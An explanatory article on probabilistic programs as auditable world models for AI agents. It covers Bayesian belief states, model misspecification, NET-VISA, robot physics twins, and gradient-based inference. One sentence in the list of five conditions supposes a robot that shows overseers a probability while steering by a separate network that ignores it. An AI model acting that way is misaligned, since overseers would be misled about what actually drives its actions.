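# Probabilistic programs as world models: whether an agent's uncertainty can be made explicit and audited

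## World models, probabilistic programs and the claim to be tested

A world model predicts how an agent's surroundings change, including in response to the agent's own actions. The agent can be a delivery robot, a game-playing program or anything else that senses something and then chooses an action. One way to write such a model is as a probabilistic program, which is code that names each quantity and gives an explicit probability wherever chance or ignorance leaves the outcome open. This approach appeals to people who want to oversee AI systems, because they hope an outsider could read the program an agent runs on and see what the agent takes to be true and how sure it is. But software has to compute many of the probabilities an overseer would care about, because they are not written in the program. It can usually compute them only approximately, and often does so with the gradient methods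 that also train neural networks.

### Why an agent needs beliefs

The simplest use of a world model is to try out actions in it before taking them. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) describes a game player who simulates a move, then the opponent's reply, and so on until the simulated game reaches a position whose value the player knows. The player then picks the move with the best chance of winning. Using the same method in life requires a model of the entire world, including the agent's own body.

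Unlike a chessboard, where every piece is visible, most environments are partly hidden from the agent. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives an extreme example in *Unifying Logic and Probability* (2015), the sensor network used to detect nuclear tests. About 90% of the detections extracted from its raw signals are false alarms. Without a list of events to start from, software has to work out from the whole stream how many earthquakes and explosions took place, where they happened, and how large they were.

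An agent in that position does not know the true state of the world, so it cannot plan from it. It can assign a probability to each state that the evidence leaves open, and researchers call these probabilities a belief state. *Programming and Reasoning in Partially Observable Probabilistic Environments* (2025) builds belief states into a programming language. In this language, an instruction to observe a variable removes from the belief state every possibility inconsistent with the reading, leaving that variable with one value. The other variables stay uncertain, though their probabilities may change.

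The arithmetic of such shifts comes from Bayesian statistics, along with four terms. A latent variable is a quantity in the model that the agent does not observe and has to infer. The prior gives the probabilities of the latent variables before the observations come in, and the posterior gives their probabilities afterwards. The likelihood is the probability of the observations for given values of the latent variables. Bayes' rule connects them:

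posterior = likelihood × prior ÷ overall probability of the observations

### Ice on a bridge

A robot reaches a footbridge in winter and cannot see whether there is ice on it. The prior probability of ice is 0.2. A frost alarm beside the bridge sounds with probability 0.9 if there is ice and 0.1 if there is none. The robot slips with probability 0.3 on ice and 0.01 otherwise. The alarm is sounding, and the robot must decide whether to cross.

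The probability of ice and an alarm together is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability of a clear bridge and a false alarm is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The total probability of an alarm is therefore 0.26, and the posterior probability of ice after an alarm is 0.18/0.26 ≈ 0.69. The chance of a slip is then 0.69 × 0.3 + 0.31 × 0.01 ≈ 0.21. It was 0.068 before the alarm sounded and would have fallen to 0.018 if the alarm had stayed silent.

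Here is the same model as a probabilistic program, in simplified Python:

```
def bridge(cross, alarm):
    ice = sample(Bernoulli(0.2))
    if ice:
        p_alarm, p_slip = 0.9, 0.3
    else:
        p_alarm, p_slip = 0.1, 0.01
    observe(Bernoulli(p_alarm), alarm)
    slip = False
    if cross:
        slip = sample(Bernoulli(p_slip))
    return ice, slip
```

A probabilistic program is code that makes random choices and states the observed outcomes, and so defines a probability distribution. `Bernoulli(0.2)` is a biased coin that comes up true with probability 0.2. Each `sample` line makes a random choice, and the `observe` line ties one outcome to what the robot's sensors picked up. The program is a very small world model because it takes the robot's action, `cross`, as an argument. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016) describes probabilistic programs as ordinary programs plus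 constructs for sampling and observing, and *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (2026) still treats this pair as the dominant design.

*Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming* (2021) explains `observe` through the crudest way to compute with it, which is to run the program many times and discard every run that disagrees with the observation. Out of 1,000 runs, about 200 have ice, and the alarm sounds in about 180 of those. It also sounds in about 80 of the 800 clear runs. That leaves 260 runs, 180 of them icy, so the probability of ice is again 0.69. If the robot crosses in all 260, it slips in about 55, a probability of 0.21. A less wasteful method keeps every run but weights icy runs by 0.9 and clear runs by 0.1, which gives the same result on average.

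The number 0.69 does not appear in the code. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* describes a probabilistic program as specifying a distribution implicitly, which inference then makes explicit. A reader can therefore learn the model's assumptions from the source, but needs inference to learn what the agent should believe after an alarm.

What the reader can do straight away is quarrel with an assumption. Suppose the robot's owner counts a fall as five times as bad as walking round by the road. Then the robot should cross only if the chance of a slip is below 0.2. Changing the single number in the second line of the program gives this:

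| Prior probability of ice | Ice, given the alarm | Slip, if the robot crosses | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.10 | cross |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.16 | cross |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.21 | go round |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.27 | go round |

The alarm always multiplies the odds of ice by nine, so the resulting odds depend on the prior. The choice flips at a prior of about 0.17, so a small error in the program's 0.2 could change it. An overseer who noticed this would want to know where the 0.2 came from. Questions like this are easy to ask about a model with named parts, and they are a fair example of what advocates of such models have in mind.

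The hand calculation worked because `ice` has two possible values, so the denominator in Bayes' rule was a sum of two products. With many latent variables it is a sum over all their combinations, or an integral, and van de Meent and colleagues call this the crux of Bayesian inference. A few models avoid this calculation. If the unknown is the bias of a coin and the prior is a Beta(α, β) distribution, the posterior is Beta(α + 1, β) after heads and Beta(α, β + 1) after tails, so inference only requires counting the flips of each kind. Staton gives an example with the same kind of prior and data in *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides from Oxford. A poll of 100 voters splits 51 to 49, and if every vote share was equally likely beforehand, the leader's chance of winning is 0.58.

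Captchas, the distorted strings that websites use to keep out bots, are a more typical case. One can write a program that picks a string at random and draws it with noise, then condition the program on a real image to infer the string. Summing over all possible strings takes time exponential in their length, so the software must approximate. It can draw samples or use variational inference, which looks for the closest match to the posterior within a simpler family of distributions. In a 2017 example that van de Meent and colleagues reproduce, noise made it nearly impossible to tell whether one letter was a B or an R, and the computed posterior reflected that uncertainty. The example is dated as machine vision, but it still illustrates well how such a model can express uncertainty.

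### The languages

Which probabilistic programming language came first depends on the definition. *Venture* (2014) says it was "arguably" BUGS, a tool that statisticians have used since the 1990s, while Russell calls IBAL (2001) the first significant one. In BUGS, every possible world has the same variables, connected in the same way. Milch, Marthi and colleagues, including Russell, removed that limit with BLOG (*BLOG*, 2005). Its models can represent uncertainty about how many objects exist and, as *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013) points out, about whether two names refer to the same object. Church, which Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues presented in *Church* (2008; online copy 2012), builds on a dialect of Lisp and makes conditioning an ordinary procedure. Their first worked example infers whether it rained, given that the grass is wet. Stan continued the statistical line from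 BUGS, and Pyro put probabilistic programs on top of PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. Gen, which MIT researchers introduced in 2019, lets users assemble their own inference algorithm for each model. *Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2022) considers this both its greatest strength and a difficulty for beginners. Four years before Gen, Russell had conceded that general-purpose inference "remains too slow" and that most real applications required an algorithm with hand-made parts.

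### Who hopes to build safer AI this way

Russell has made the most explicit safety case for probabilistic programming. In February 2022 the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which he heads, announced in *Schmidt Futures Launches AI2050 to Protect Our Human Future* that he had joined a fellowship programme to work on probabilistic programming. The goals of the work include interpretability and provable safety. In a 2023 interview, Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he describes the aim as AI that is "well-founded", meaning that people can understand rigorously how the system works, what it knows and wants, and what it will do. He contrasts this with black-box deep learning and hopes to redirect effort away from it.

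Russell argues that general-purpose AI needs to represent what it knows and reason with it. To invent a gravitational-wave detector, for example, a system must know physics, and it can't have learned that physics by looking at billions of gravitational-wave detectors. He thinks probabilistic programs suit a world that the system knows only in part. Schmidt Sciences' project description, *Stuart Russell*, adds formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system meets a specification, and a theory of how to build agents from components. It calls the combined approach an alternative bet to deep learning.

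"Bet" seems the right word. The description lists five research papers from 2023 and 2024. Only one, a paper on sampling methods written with members of the MIT group, has probabilistic programs in its title. Another reports a search for signs of planning inside a chess-playing neural network. None of the five titles mentions a general-purpose agent of the kind the project is meant to produce.

Older and firmer evidence that an explicit model can outperform competing software comes from NET-VISA, the system for the nuclear-test network. It explicitly models the geophysics, including how often events occur, how waves travel, and how likely each station is to detect them. Russell reports that, on data from 2009, NET-VISA missed 11.1% of 27,294 events of magnitude 3 to 4, while the United Nations' automated bulletin missed 27.4%. The comparison is old by AI standards, and NET-VISA needed a special-purpose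 inference algorithm. The system also takes no actions, so the result shows that such a model can be accurate about hidden events but leaves open whether one can guide an agent.

The other main group is MIT's Probabilistic Computing Project under Vikash Mansinghka, a co-author of Church and Gen. In a recorded talk, *Scaling Inference Mission*, Mansinghka (2022) set out a plan to scale up "symbolic generative world models", which are small programs, learned from data, that engineers can read and edit. One of his examples, the vision system 3DP3, builds a three-dimensional model of a mug from a few images and remains uncertain about the inside, which no image has shown. He said the approach was more accurate than a strong deep-learning system on thousands of cluttered household scenes, but about eight times slower.

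Those results date from 2022, and work on both deep learning and probabilistic programs has continued since. The *Quest for Intelligence annual report 2025* (MIT Quest for Intelligence, 2025) lists the Scaling Inference Platform among the tools that support the Quest's research, and CHI FRO, a research organisation that collaborates with the Quest, is developing Gen as open-source software. The Probabilistic Computation Project (2026), a related effort hosted at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, makes the boldest claim, that probabilistic programs, unlike neural networks, can "report what they know, what they don’t, and why". That contrast is disputable, because neural networks can also output probabilities and the probabilities a probabilistic program outputs can be wrong.

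Staton is more guarded. In his slides, he calls probabilistic programming languages "one good candidate" for the world models in the guaranteed safe AI proposal, a plan to prove AI systems safe relative to an explicit model of their environment. He also asks who writes that model.

### Five conditions

The claim to be tested is that a world model written as a probabilistic program expresses uncertainty in a form that outsiders can audit. In an audit, someone who did not build the model examines its variables, assumptions, probabilities and computations. For the overseer to learn from the audit what the agent believes and how sure it is, five conditions must all hold. The division into five is this reference's own. The bridge example shows how a model can fail any of them except the one about size, which needs a larger example.

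1. The uncertainty is represented. The program has a variable for ice and none for a broken alarm, so no amount of inference will raise the possibility that the alarm is stuck on. Nor does the bare 0.2 record whether it rests on ten years of weather data or on a guess, a matter of the different kinds of uncertainty.

2. The uncertainty is computed accurately. If approximate inference returned 0.4 for ice instead of 0.69, the chance of a slip would come out at 0.13 and the robot would cross. The source code would look exactly as it does now.

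3. The uncertainty is attached to variables that mean what they say. `ice` is only a label. If a neural network supplied its value from camera images, the variable might in fact track snow on the railings, and the posterior would be a precise statement about the wrong thing.

4. The model is small enough to inspect. Eleven lines are. But Russell gives a toy model of burglar alarms with at most three earthquake regions and at most four houses in each, and those few statements already allow 317,680,374 possible worlds. A short text can have consequences that nobody can survey by reading.

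5. The agent uses the uncertainty. A robot could carry the bridge program, print 0.21 on a display for its overseers, and take its steering from a separate neural network that never receives the number.

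## What it takes for uncertainty to be explicit

The first of the five conditions is that the model represents the uncertainty at all, as the bridge program does for ice but not for a broken alarm. Uncertainty is explicit when a reader can find in the model the quantity in doubt, its possible values, the probability of each value, and the rule by which evidence would change those probabilities. A bare confidence score, such as the 0.82 an image classifier attaches to the label "box", doesn't qualify because it lacks the other possible values and the rule for updating their probabilities.

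*Semantic Bayesian World Models* (Soru, 2026) gives the example of a security camera that picks up someone at a garden gate late in the evening. The vision software returns 0.99 for a person, 0.82 for a box and 0.4 for a uniform. The household wants to know whether the visitor is a burglar or a courier, which none of those scores measures. Soru's design makes the visitor's goal a variable, with theft, delivery and a social visit among its values. It takes the burglary rate from the police and the expected parcels from the household's own records. If the household cancels an order, one probability changes and the posterior changes with it, and a person can trace how. The paper proposes this design without testing it in experiments, and Soru concedes that confidences taken from language models vary with the model and the phrasing.

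Even a score about the right question may not show how much evidence it is based on. In Staton's poll of 100 voters, the leader had 51% support, which gave a 0.58 chance of winning. With 51% support among 10,000 voters, the chance under the same model would be about 0.98.

### Chance and ignorance

On ice, the robot slips with probability 0.3. Even if its owner knew this figure was exactly right and could see the ice, they couldn't say whether the robot would slip on its next crossing. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance and remains even for someone who knows the model exactly. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Doubts about whether there is ice tonight and whether the 0.3 is right are both epistemic.

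The original program has no place for doubt about the 0.3, which is a constant. Its author can make one by turning the constant into a latent variable:

```
rate = sample(Beta(3, 7))
```

The program then uses `rate` instead of 0.3 when there is ice. A Beta(α, β) prior has a mean of α/(α + β), and it acts roughly as if the robot had already seen α slips and β safe crossings. Beta(3, 7) and Beta(300, 700) therefore both predict a slip rate of 0.30, but they are very different beliefs:

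| | Beta(3, 7) | Beta(300, 700) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted slip rate on ice | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Range holding 95% of the probability | 0.07 to 0.60 | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| Prediction after one slip | 0.36 | 0.301 |
| Chance of ten icy crossings without a slip | 0.087 | 0.029 |

In the last row, a run of ten safe crossings is three times as likely under the vaguer prior, because that prior gives more probability to ice that is hardly slippery. A planner given only the number 0.30 would compute 0.7¹⁰, or 0.028, in both cases and miss this difference.

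A short formula separates the two sources of uncertainty about a single crossing, counting a slip as 1 and a safe crossing as 0:

variance of the outcome = average of rate × (1 − rate) + variance of the rate

The total variance is 0.21 under both priors. The variance of the rate, which is the epistemic part, is 1/11 of the total under Beta(3, 7) and 1/1,001 under Beta(300, 700).

The line between chance and ignorance depends on which variables the model includes. If the owner added a variable for the thickness of the ice, some of the uncertainty now counted as chance in the 0.3 would become ignorance that could be removed by drilling to measure the ice. An auditor should therefore read "aleatoric" as "chance relative to the model's variables".

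### How many alarms, and which program

So far the program's author has known which objects exist. Suppose the robot hears two alarms. If they come from two devices that err independently, each alarm multiplies the odds of ice by nine, and the probability of ice is 0.95. If they come from one device whose sound always echoes, the second sound leaves the probability at 0.69. A program that starts with equal probabilities for two devices and for one device with an echo gives a probability of 0.80 for ice and 0.60 for the echo.

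Researchers call a model open-universe if it leaves open how many objects exist and which observations come from the same object. BLOG is a language for such models, but uncertain identity remains a difficult problem. Soru, writing about knowledge that machines share over the web, counts it among the hardest open questions.

An agent can also be uncertain about the program itself. This structural uncertainty is about which variables the program should have and how they should connect. For example, an alternative to the bridge program might include a 5% chance that the alarm is stuck on. After an alarm, the probability of ice is then 0.61 instead of 0.69, and the probability of a slip is 0.19 instead of 0.21. Hardly anyone would object to adding this variable, but it puts the chance of a slip below the owner's threshold of 0.2, so the robot now crosses.

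Bayes' rule can weigh the two programs just as it weighs ice against no ice. It multiplies each program's prior probability by the probability that the program gave to the observations. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) see this as the solution in theory to a common fault of machine learning, confident error in novel situations. The system would hold a posterior over many world models instead of relying on one. Computing that posterior exactly is usually intractable, so in practice researchers use approximations, such as algorithms that search over programs, or ensembles of neural networks. Even with unlimited computing power, the method works only if at least one of the candidate models is right, or close to right.

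### When every candidate is wrong

Suppose two programs disagree only about the slip rate on ice. One fixes it at 0.2, the other at 0.9, and the owner gives them equal prior probabilities. The true rate is 0.5. The robot makes 40 crossings on ice and slips on 20 of them.

The 0.2 program gives each slip a probability of 0.2 and each safe crossing 0.8, so one of each has probability 0.16. For the 0.9 program the same product is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. There are 20 slips and 20 safe crossings, so the evidence favours the 0.2 program by a factor of

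(0.16 / 0.09)²⁰ ≈ 99,000

Its posterior probability is 0.99999, and it is wrong by a wide margin.

Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning that no setting of the model matches the real process. The arithmetic is correct. Bayes' rule compares only the rates included in the model, and 0.2 fits these crossings less badly than 0.9. More data makes the problem worse. After 80 crossings with the same share of slips, the odds in favor of 0.2 would be about ten billion to one. Epistemic uncertainty would have shrunk, as it should with more data, but the estimate would still be just as wrong.

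Using this posterior, the robot would put its chance of slipping after an alarm at 0.14 and cross, when the real chance is 0.35. An auditor who looked only at the posterior would think the robot had overwhelming evidence. The author can't simply add "none of the above" to the list of candidates, because Bayes' rule would then need the probability of 20 slips in 40 crossings if every listed candidate were false, and nobody can supply that without writing another model.

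### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to check whether the winning program could plausibly have produced the data. In repeated simulations of 40 crossings with a slip rate of 0.2, 20 or more slips turn up about once in 46,000 runs. This is called a predictive check, and the program fails it badly. A calibration test, which compares stated probabilities with frequencies, would catch the same error. But a predictive check doesn't provide a replacement for a program that fails, and it tests only the feature that someone chose to compare. If slips came in clumps on particular mornings, a program with the right overall rate would still pass a check on the total.

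The author could instead widen the class of models, for instance with a third program that treats every slip rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand. After the 40 crossings, this program beats the 0.2 program by about 1,460 to 1, and its posterior centres on 0.5. Had the 0.2 program been right and the robot slipped 8 times in 40, the wide program would have trailed by only about 6 to 1. Widening a realistic model has a greater drawback, because each added possibility gives software more to compute and people more to read. Any wider program also still makes assumptions that could be wrong. This one assumes that the slip rate is the same every night.

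Tempered posteriors reduce the overconfidence by raising the likelihood to a power below 1, so that each observation counts for less. With a power of 0.1, the odds for the 0.2 program drop from 99,000 to 1 to about 3 to 1. But the two wrong programs stay in the same order, and the missing 0.5 still gets no weight. Tempering also discounts good evidence. Under Beta(3, 7), one slip would move the prediction from 0.30 to 0.307 rather than to 0.36. The power is also hard to choose well without knowing how wrong the model is.

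Sometimes nobody has good grounds for assigning a single probability, for example to a stranger tampering with the alarm. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, and one formal response is to use a set of probabilities instead. If the owner will say only that the slip rate on ice lies between 0.2 and 0.9, the chance of a slip after an alarm lies between 0.14 and 0.63. This range reflects what the owner knows, but it includes the threshold of 0.2, so the robot needs another rule to decide whether to cross. If it plans for the worst case, it goes round, and with wide enough sets it will never cross a bridge.

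Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can model human behaviour both readably and accurately, so they suggest that a world model give a set of behaviours for each person, and that the proof of safety cover every behaviour in the set. How to combine such sets with ordinary probabilities is unsettled, and the version of their paper that Staton reproduces calls it "a key challenge".

They offer a simple bound for doubt about the model as a whole. Suppose that at each step the model has a chance of at most ε of going wrong, given that it has been right so far. A policy that is provably safe in the model over n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, the bound after 1,000 steps is 0.37, while one in a million gives 0.999. The bound is therefore useful only with a good estimate of ε, and the model's own posterior is a poor guide to it. In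 the slip example, taking ε from the posterior would have given a tiny value.

Critics say the world is too complex for an adequate model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, since people can dispute an assumption they can see. But both programs in the slip example were perfectly legible, and that did not supply the missing candidate.

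### NET-VISA

NET-VISA, the monitoring software for the nuclear test ban treaty, is a strong example of an open-universe model in practical use, since it has to infer how many events took place. People wrote the structure of its model, which covers both geophysics and false alarms. The model reserves some probability for events in places with no record of earthquakes, which matters for catching a secret test. The software proposes events, adjusts them, reassigns detections among them, and drops any event whose detections are easier to explain as noise.

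Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues report in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* that the inference algorithm searches for the single most probable set of events. If 20 doubtful events are each real with probability 0.9, independently of the rest, the most probable set contains all 20, but the chance that the whole set is correct is only about 0.12. NET-VISA does give analysts a score for each event, which compares the hypothesis that it happened with the hypothesis that it did not, but it does not give them the probabilities of the alternative sets.

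Until recently, NET-VISA retrained its priors every week, and experts worried that an error in training could interrupt operations. The new version's priors draw on about ten years of data. In a test on events from 13 May to 8 July, Shashkin and colleagues compared its output with the Late Event Bulletin, which human analysts compile. Overlap rose from 0.770 to 0.780. Mismatch, an error measure that weights a missed event about ten times as heavily as a false one, fell from 0.233 to 0.228. These gains are small, and the main benefit was stability. However, ten-year priors describe how a station behaves on average, so they would presumably be slow to reflect a sensor that went bad last month.

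The bulletin is also not a fully independent benchmark, because analysts have used NET-VISA as an additional scanner since January 2018. Ali, Qorbani and colleagues (2023) found in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA* that it added about 4.6% to the number of events in the bulletin.

NET-VISA's promotion from extra scanner to main tool has been slow. A conference talk, *Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (2023), still presented the software as work in progress. CTBTO (2026), which runs the monitoring network, reports that in 2025 its technical working group accepted NET-VISA, with the long-term priors, as the starting point for analysts in provisional operations. This decision approves replacing the existing algorithm but does not mean the switch is complete. Human analysts will still review what the software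 finds.

### From shapes to physics

3DP3, which Gothoskar and colleagues published in 2021, applies a similar approach to indoor scenes. Its latent variables are the objects' three-dimensional shapes, their positions, and which objects touch. The program renders a candidate scene as a depth image, which records distance instead of colour, and inference searches for scenes whose rendering fits what the camera recorded. This is how the mug in Mansinghka's talk could have a definite outside and an uncertain inside. Dalrymple and colleagues cite later work, including a 2023 system that starts from a coarse three-dimensional model and refines it in steps.

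People wrote the structure of 3DP3, so its omissions are easy to find. Its objects have no mass or coefficient of friction. It can infer that a mug is at the edge of a shelf and assign a probability to that position, but it doesn't estimate whether the mug will fall.

Hu, Chandirasekar and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction*, add the physics. A digital twin is a simulation that follows a real scene. Theirs gives each object a distribution over mass, friction, bounciness and damping. To judge a spot for an object, it draws four settings of these properties, simulates the placement under each, and counts how many of the simulations end in collapse. The comparison system is the same twin with every distribution collapsed to its mean. A simulated robot arm then carried out the placements:

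| How the system chose the spot | Tipping failures | Sliding failures |
|---|---|---|
| Used the requested spot | 38.6% | 32.9% |
| Geometry only | 25.0% | 32.9% |
| Geometry, allowing for placement error | 0.3% | 32.9% |
| Physics, one value per property | 25.8% | 16.2% |
| Physics, four sampled values per property | 18.3% | 11.7% |

Sampling led to fewer failures than the single estimate for both tipping and sliding. But a geometric test did better on tipping, failing once in 360 trials while the sampled physics failed 66 times. The test used one fixed mass for each object but allowed for a few millimetres of placement error. Hu and colleagues attribute its success to this safety margin rather than to better knowledge, since the allowance prevents tipping even when the robot places objects perfectly. The geometric test ignored friction, so only the physics helped with sliding. Combining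 sampled physics with the allowance for placement error kept failures at or below 3% in every type of scene tested.

Another of their experiments shows why an agent's results can be a poor guide to whether its beliefs are true. In simulated drops of objects with an uncertain centre of mass, adding a variable for the centre of mass cut tipping failures from 40.5% to 16.8%. Most of that improvement remained when the true centre of mass did not vary. The extra uncertainty had made the system more cautious, which reduced failures even though the stated reason for the caution was false.

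The distributions offered some protection against a wrong belief. The twin assumed an average friction of 0.60. When the true value was 0.42, so that objects slid more easily than expected, the twin's advantage over the single estimate grew from a few percentage points to 18.9. The advantage shrank to 2.6 points when the true value was 0.78. This protection covers only quantities that have a distribution, and the registry of known objects, for example, has none.

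The team also tested the twin with eight people, who completed 19 of 24 stacking tasks with its guidance and 17 of 24 without it. This sample is too small to support a conclusion. The interface also nudged objects towards safer spots, so the result cannot show whether people understood the uncertainty they saw.

For the robot trials, the researchers set the distributions by hand. In the live system, a vision-language model (a neural network that interprets images and text together) estimates each property, and its confidence in the estimate determines the spread. The twin's explicit uncertainty would then depend on just a confidence score, which the trials did not test. Hu and colleagues also write out the Bayesian update for revising the distributions with new evidence but have not implemented it, so a robot that has just watched a cup slide off a ramp would assume the same friction for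 its next attempt.

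## How gradients are used to compute beliefs

Software must carry out an update rule like the one Hu and colleagues wrote down to produce beliefs, and the second of the five conditions is that it does so accurately. When the latent variables are continuous, the software often uses gradients. The gradient of a quantity lists how fast it changes as each of its inputs changes. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses gradients to draw samples from the posterior, while variational inference uses them to fit a simpler distribution to the posterior.

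### Why exact posteriors are usually out of reach

The denominator in Bayes' rule, which statisticians call the evidence, is hard to compute. The numerator, likelihood × prior, is the joint density. Software can easily compute it for any one setting of the latent variables by running the program with those values fixed and multiplying the probabilities along the way. Computing the evidence requires adding up the joint density over every possible setting. With 100 grid values for each of ten latent variables, there are 10²⁰ settings, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 3,000 years.

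Importance sampling replaces the grid with random guesses and, as in the bridge example, weights them by how well they explain the observations. *Probabilistic Programming with Vectorized Programmable Inference* (Becker, Huot and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this works poorly. The model, written in a version of the Gen language for graphics processors called GenJAX, fits a quadratic curve to data points and gives each point a 10% prior chance of being an outlier unrelated to the curve. Even with 100,000 guesses, about as many as the graphics card could hold, importance sampling returned a wide spread of curves, several of which fitted the data badly. The paper attributes this to the inference method rather than the model.

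Gradients help because they do not depend on the evidence:

log posterior = log joint density − log evidence

The evidence does not depend on the latent variables, so the gradient of its logarithm with respect to them is zero. The gradient of the log posterior therefore equals the gradient of the log joint density. Software can compute this gradient from the program by automatic differentiation, which is also used to train neural networks. The software can then identify which nearby settings of the latent variables are more probable without calculating how probable any of them is.

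### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Suppose a robot weighs two parcels on the same worn scale. For each parcel, the error is the true weight minus the reading, in kilograms. The robot's posterior for each error is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The errors have a correlation of 0.9, because a scale that reads too low for one parcel will probably read too low for the other. According to the readings, the robot could carry 2 more kilograms, so it is overloaded if the errors add up to more than 2. The sum of the errors has variance 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8, which gives an overload probability of 0.15. Real posteriors seldom allow an exact calculation like this, but here we can use it to check the approximate methods.

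Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the latent variables as the position of a puck that slides without friction over a landscape. The height of the landscape is minus the log joint density, so probable settings lie in the valleys. The method repeats three steps:

1. Give the puck a random push, by drawing a momentum for each latent variable from a standard normal distribution.
2. Simulate its slide in small steps. In each step, the gradient changes the momentum and the momentum changes the position.
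3. Compare the puck's total energy, which is its height plus half its squared momentum, at the start and the end. If the energy has not risen, accept the end point as the next sample. If it has risen by Δ, accept the end point with probability e^(−Δ), and otherwise count the starting point again.

In the parcel example, the probable settings form a narrow valley where the two errors are nearly equal. If the first error is 1 and the second is 0, the gradient pushes the first down with a force of 5.3 and the second up with a force of 4.7, back towards the valley floor. If both errors are 1, the force on each is only 0.5, towards zero. A puck that starts there with momenta of −1 and −0.6 reaches errors of −0.99 and −0.97 after ten steps of size 0.2. It crosses most of the distribution in one slide, while a method that takes small random steps would cover that distance slowly.

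A perfect simulation would keep the total energy constant, and every end point would be accepted. Here the energy is 1.206 at both ends. With three steps of size 0.6, the energy rises by 0.31 and the chance of acceptance falls to 0.73. At a step size of 0.7, the simulation becomes unstable, and the method rejects the end point of almost every long simulation. The accept step corrects for these errors, so in the long run each region's share of the samples matches its posterior probability. The step uses only the difference between two log joint densities, so the evidence cancels out.

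A thousand independent samples would put the overload probability at 0.15, give or take 0.01. Successive samples from this method are usually not independent, so it may need more of them to reach the same precision. Each sample also requires computing a series of gradients, and each gradient normally uses all the data.

Getting the right answer can also take a very long run. Suppose a robot could be in either of two identical corridors ten metres apart, and its position within each has a standard deviation of one metre. From the middle of one corridor, the puck has about a one-in-a-million chance of drawing enough momentum to reach the other. A run of a few thousand samples would then assign nearly all the probability to one corridor, when each should get 50%.

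### Variational inference and its lower bound

Variational inference turns computing the posterior into an optimisation problem. It fits a simpler distribution, called the guide, to the posterior, and the programmer chooses the guide's family. Baudart, Hirzel and Mandel write in *Deep Probabilistic Programming Languages* (2018) that the method tends to be faster than sampling and better suited to large datasets. In their example, a coin lands heads twice in ten flips, and every bias was considered equally likely beforehand. The guide is a Beta distribution with two adjustable numbers, both starting at 1.

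The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from guide to posterior. To compute it, draw values from the guide and average the log of the guide's density minus the log of the posterior's. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It looks impossible to compute, since it contains the unknown posterior, but a rearrangement of Bayes' rule gets round this. For any setting x of the latent variables,

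log evidence = log joint(x) − log posterior(x)

Adding and subtracting log guide(x) leaves the total unchanged:

log evidence = [log joint(x) − log guide(x)] + [log guide(x) − log posterior(x)]

Now average both sides over values of x drawn from the guide. The left side is a constant and stays as it is. The second bracket becomes the divergence from guide to posterior. The average of the first bracket is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

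log evidence = ELBO + divergence from guide to posterior

The log evidence equals the ELBO plus the divergence. Because the divergence is never negative, the ELBO can't exceed the log evidence. Raising the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount, which brings the guide closer to the posterior. The ELBO contains only the joint density and the guide, both of which can be computed.

In the coin example, the evidence, or the probability of that exact sequence of flips, is 1/495, and its logarithm is −6.20. When both of the guide's numbers are 1, it treats every bias as equally likely, and the ELBO is −10. The gap of 3.80 between the log evidence and the ELBO is the divergence from this guide to the posterior. The optimiser then adjusts the two numbers until they reach 3 and 9. Beta(3, 9) is the exact posterior, so the ELBO rises to −6.20 and the divergence falls to zero.

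This worked because the family of guides contained the posterior. Usually it doesn't, and the log evidence is also unknown, so an ELBO of −10 could come from a poor guide or from data that are improbable under the model. Software also commonly adjusts the model's own parameters at the same time (Becker, Lew and colleagues, 2024, *Probabilistic Programming with Programmable Variational Inference*). In that case, a rising ELBO may also mean that the model has changed to fit the data. An auditor therefore can't judge a belief's accuracy from the ELBO and needs separate diagnostics.

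### Two ways to estimate a gradient

The optimiser uses the gradient of the ELBO with respect to the guide's parameters to raise the ELBO. The ELBO is an average over draws from the guide, and changing the parameters changes where the draws fall. Software usually can't compute this average exactly, so it estimates the gradient from a few random draws. The estimate should be unbiased, meaning right on average, and have low variance, because a noisy gradient slows the optimiser.

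A small example shows how the two standard estimators differ. Let x have a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The mean of x² is μ² + 1, so its gradient with respect to μ is 2μ, which is 6 when μ is 3. Suppose software must estimate this gradient by sampling.

The reparameterised estimator writes x as μ + ε, where ε is standard normal noise that does not depend on μ. Each draw is then a smooth function of μ, and the derivative of (μ + ε)² with respect to μ is 2(μ + ε), or 2x, which has mean 6 and variance 4.

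The score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE, leaves x² alone and differentiates the probability of each draw instead. It multiplies x² by the derivative of the log density, which for this distribution is x − μ. The average of x²(x − 3) is also 6, but its variance is 222. Three draws show why:

| Noise ε | x | Reparameterised: 2x | Score-function: x²(x − 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 4 | −4 |
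| 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

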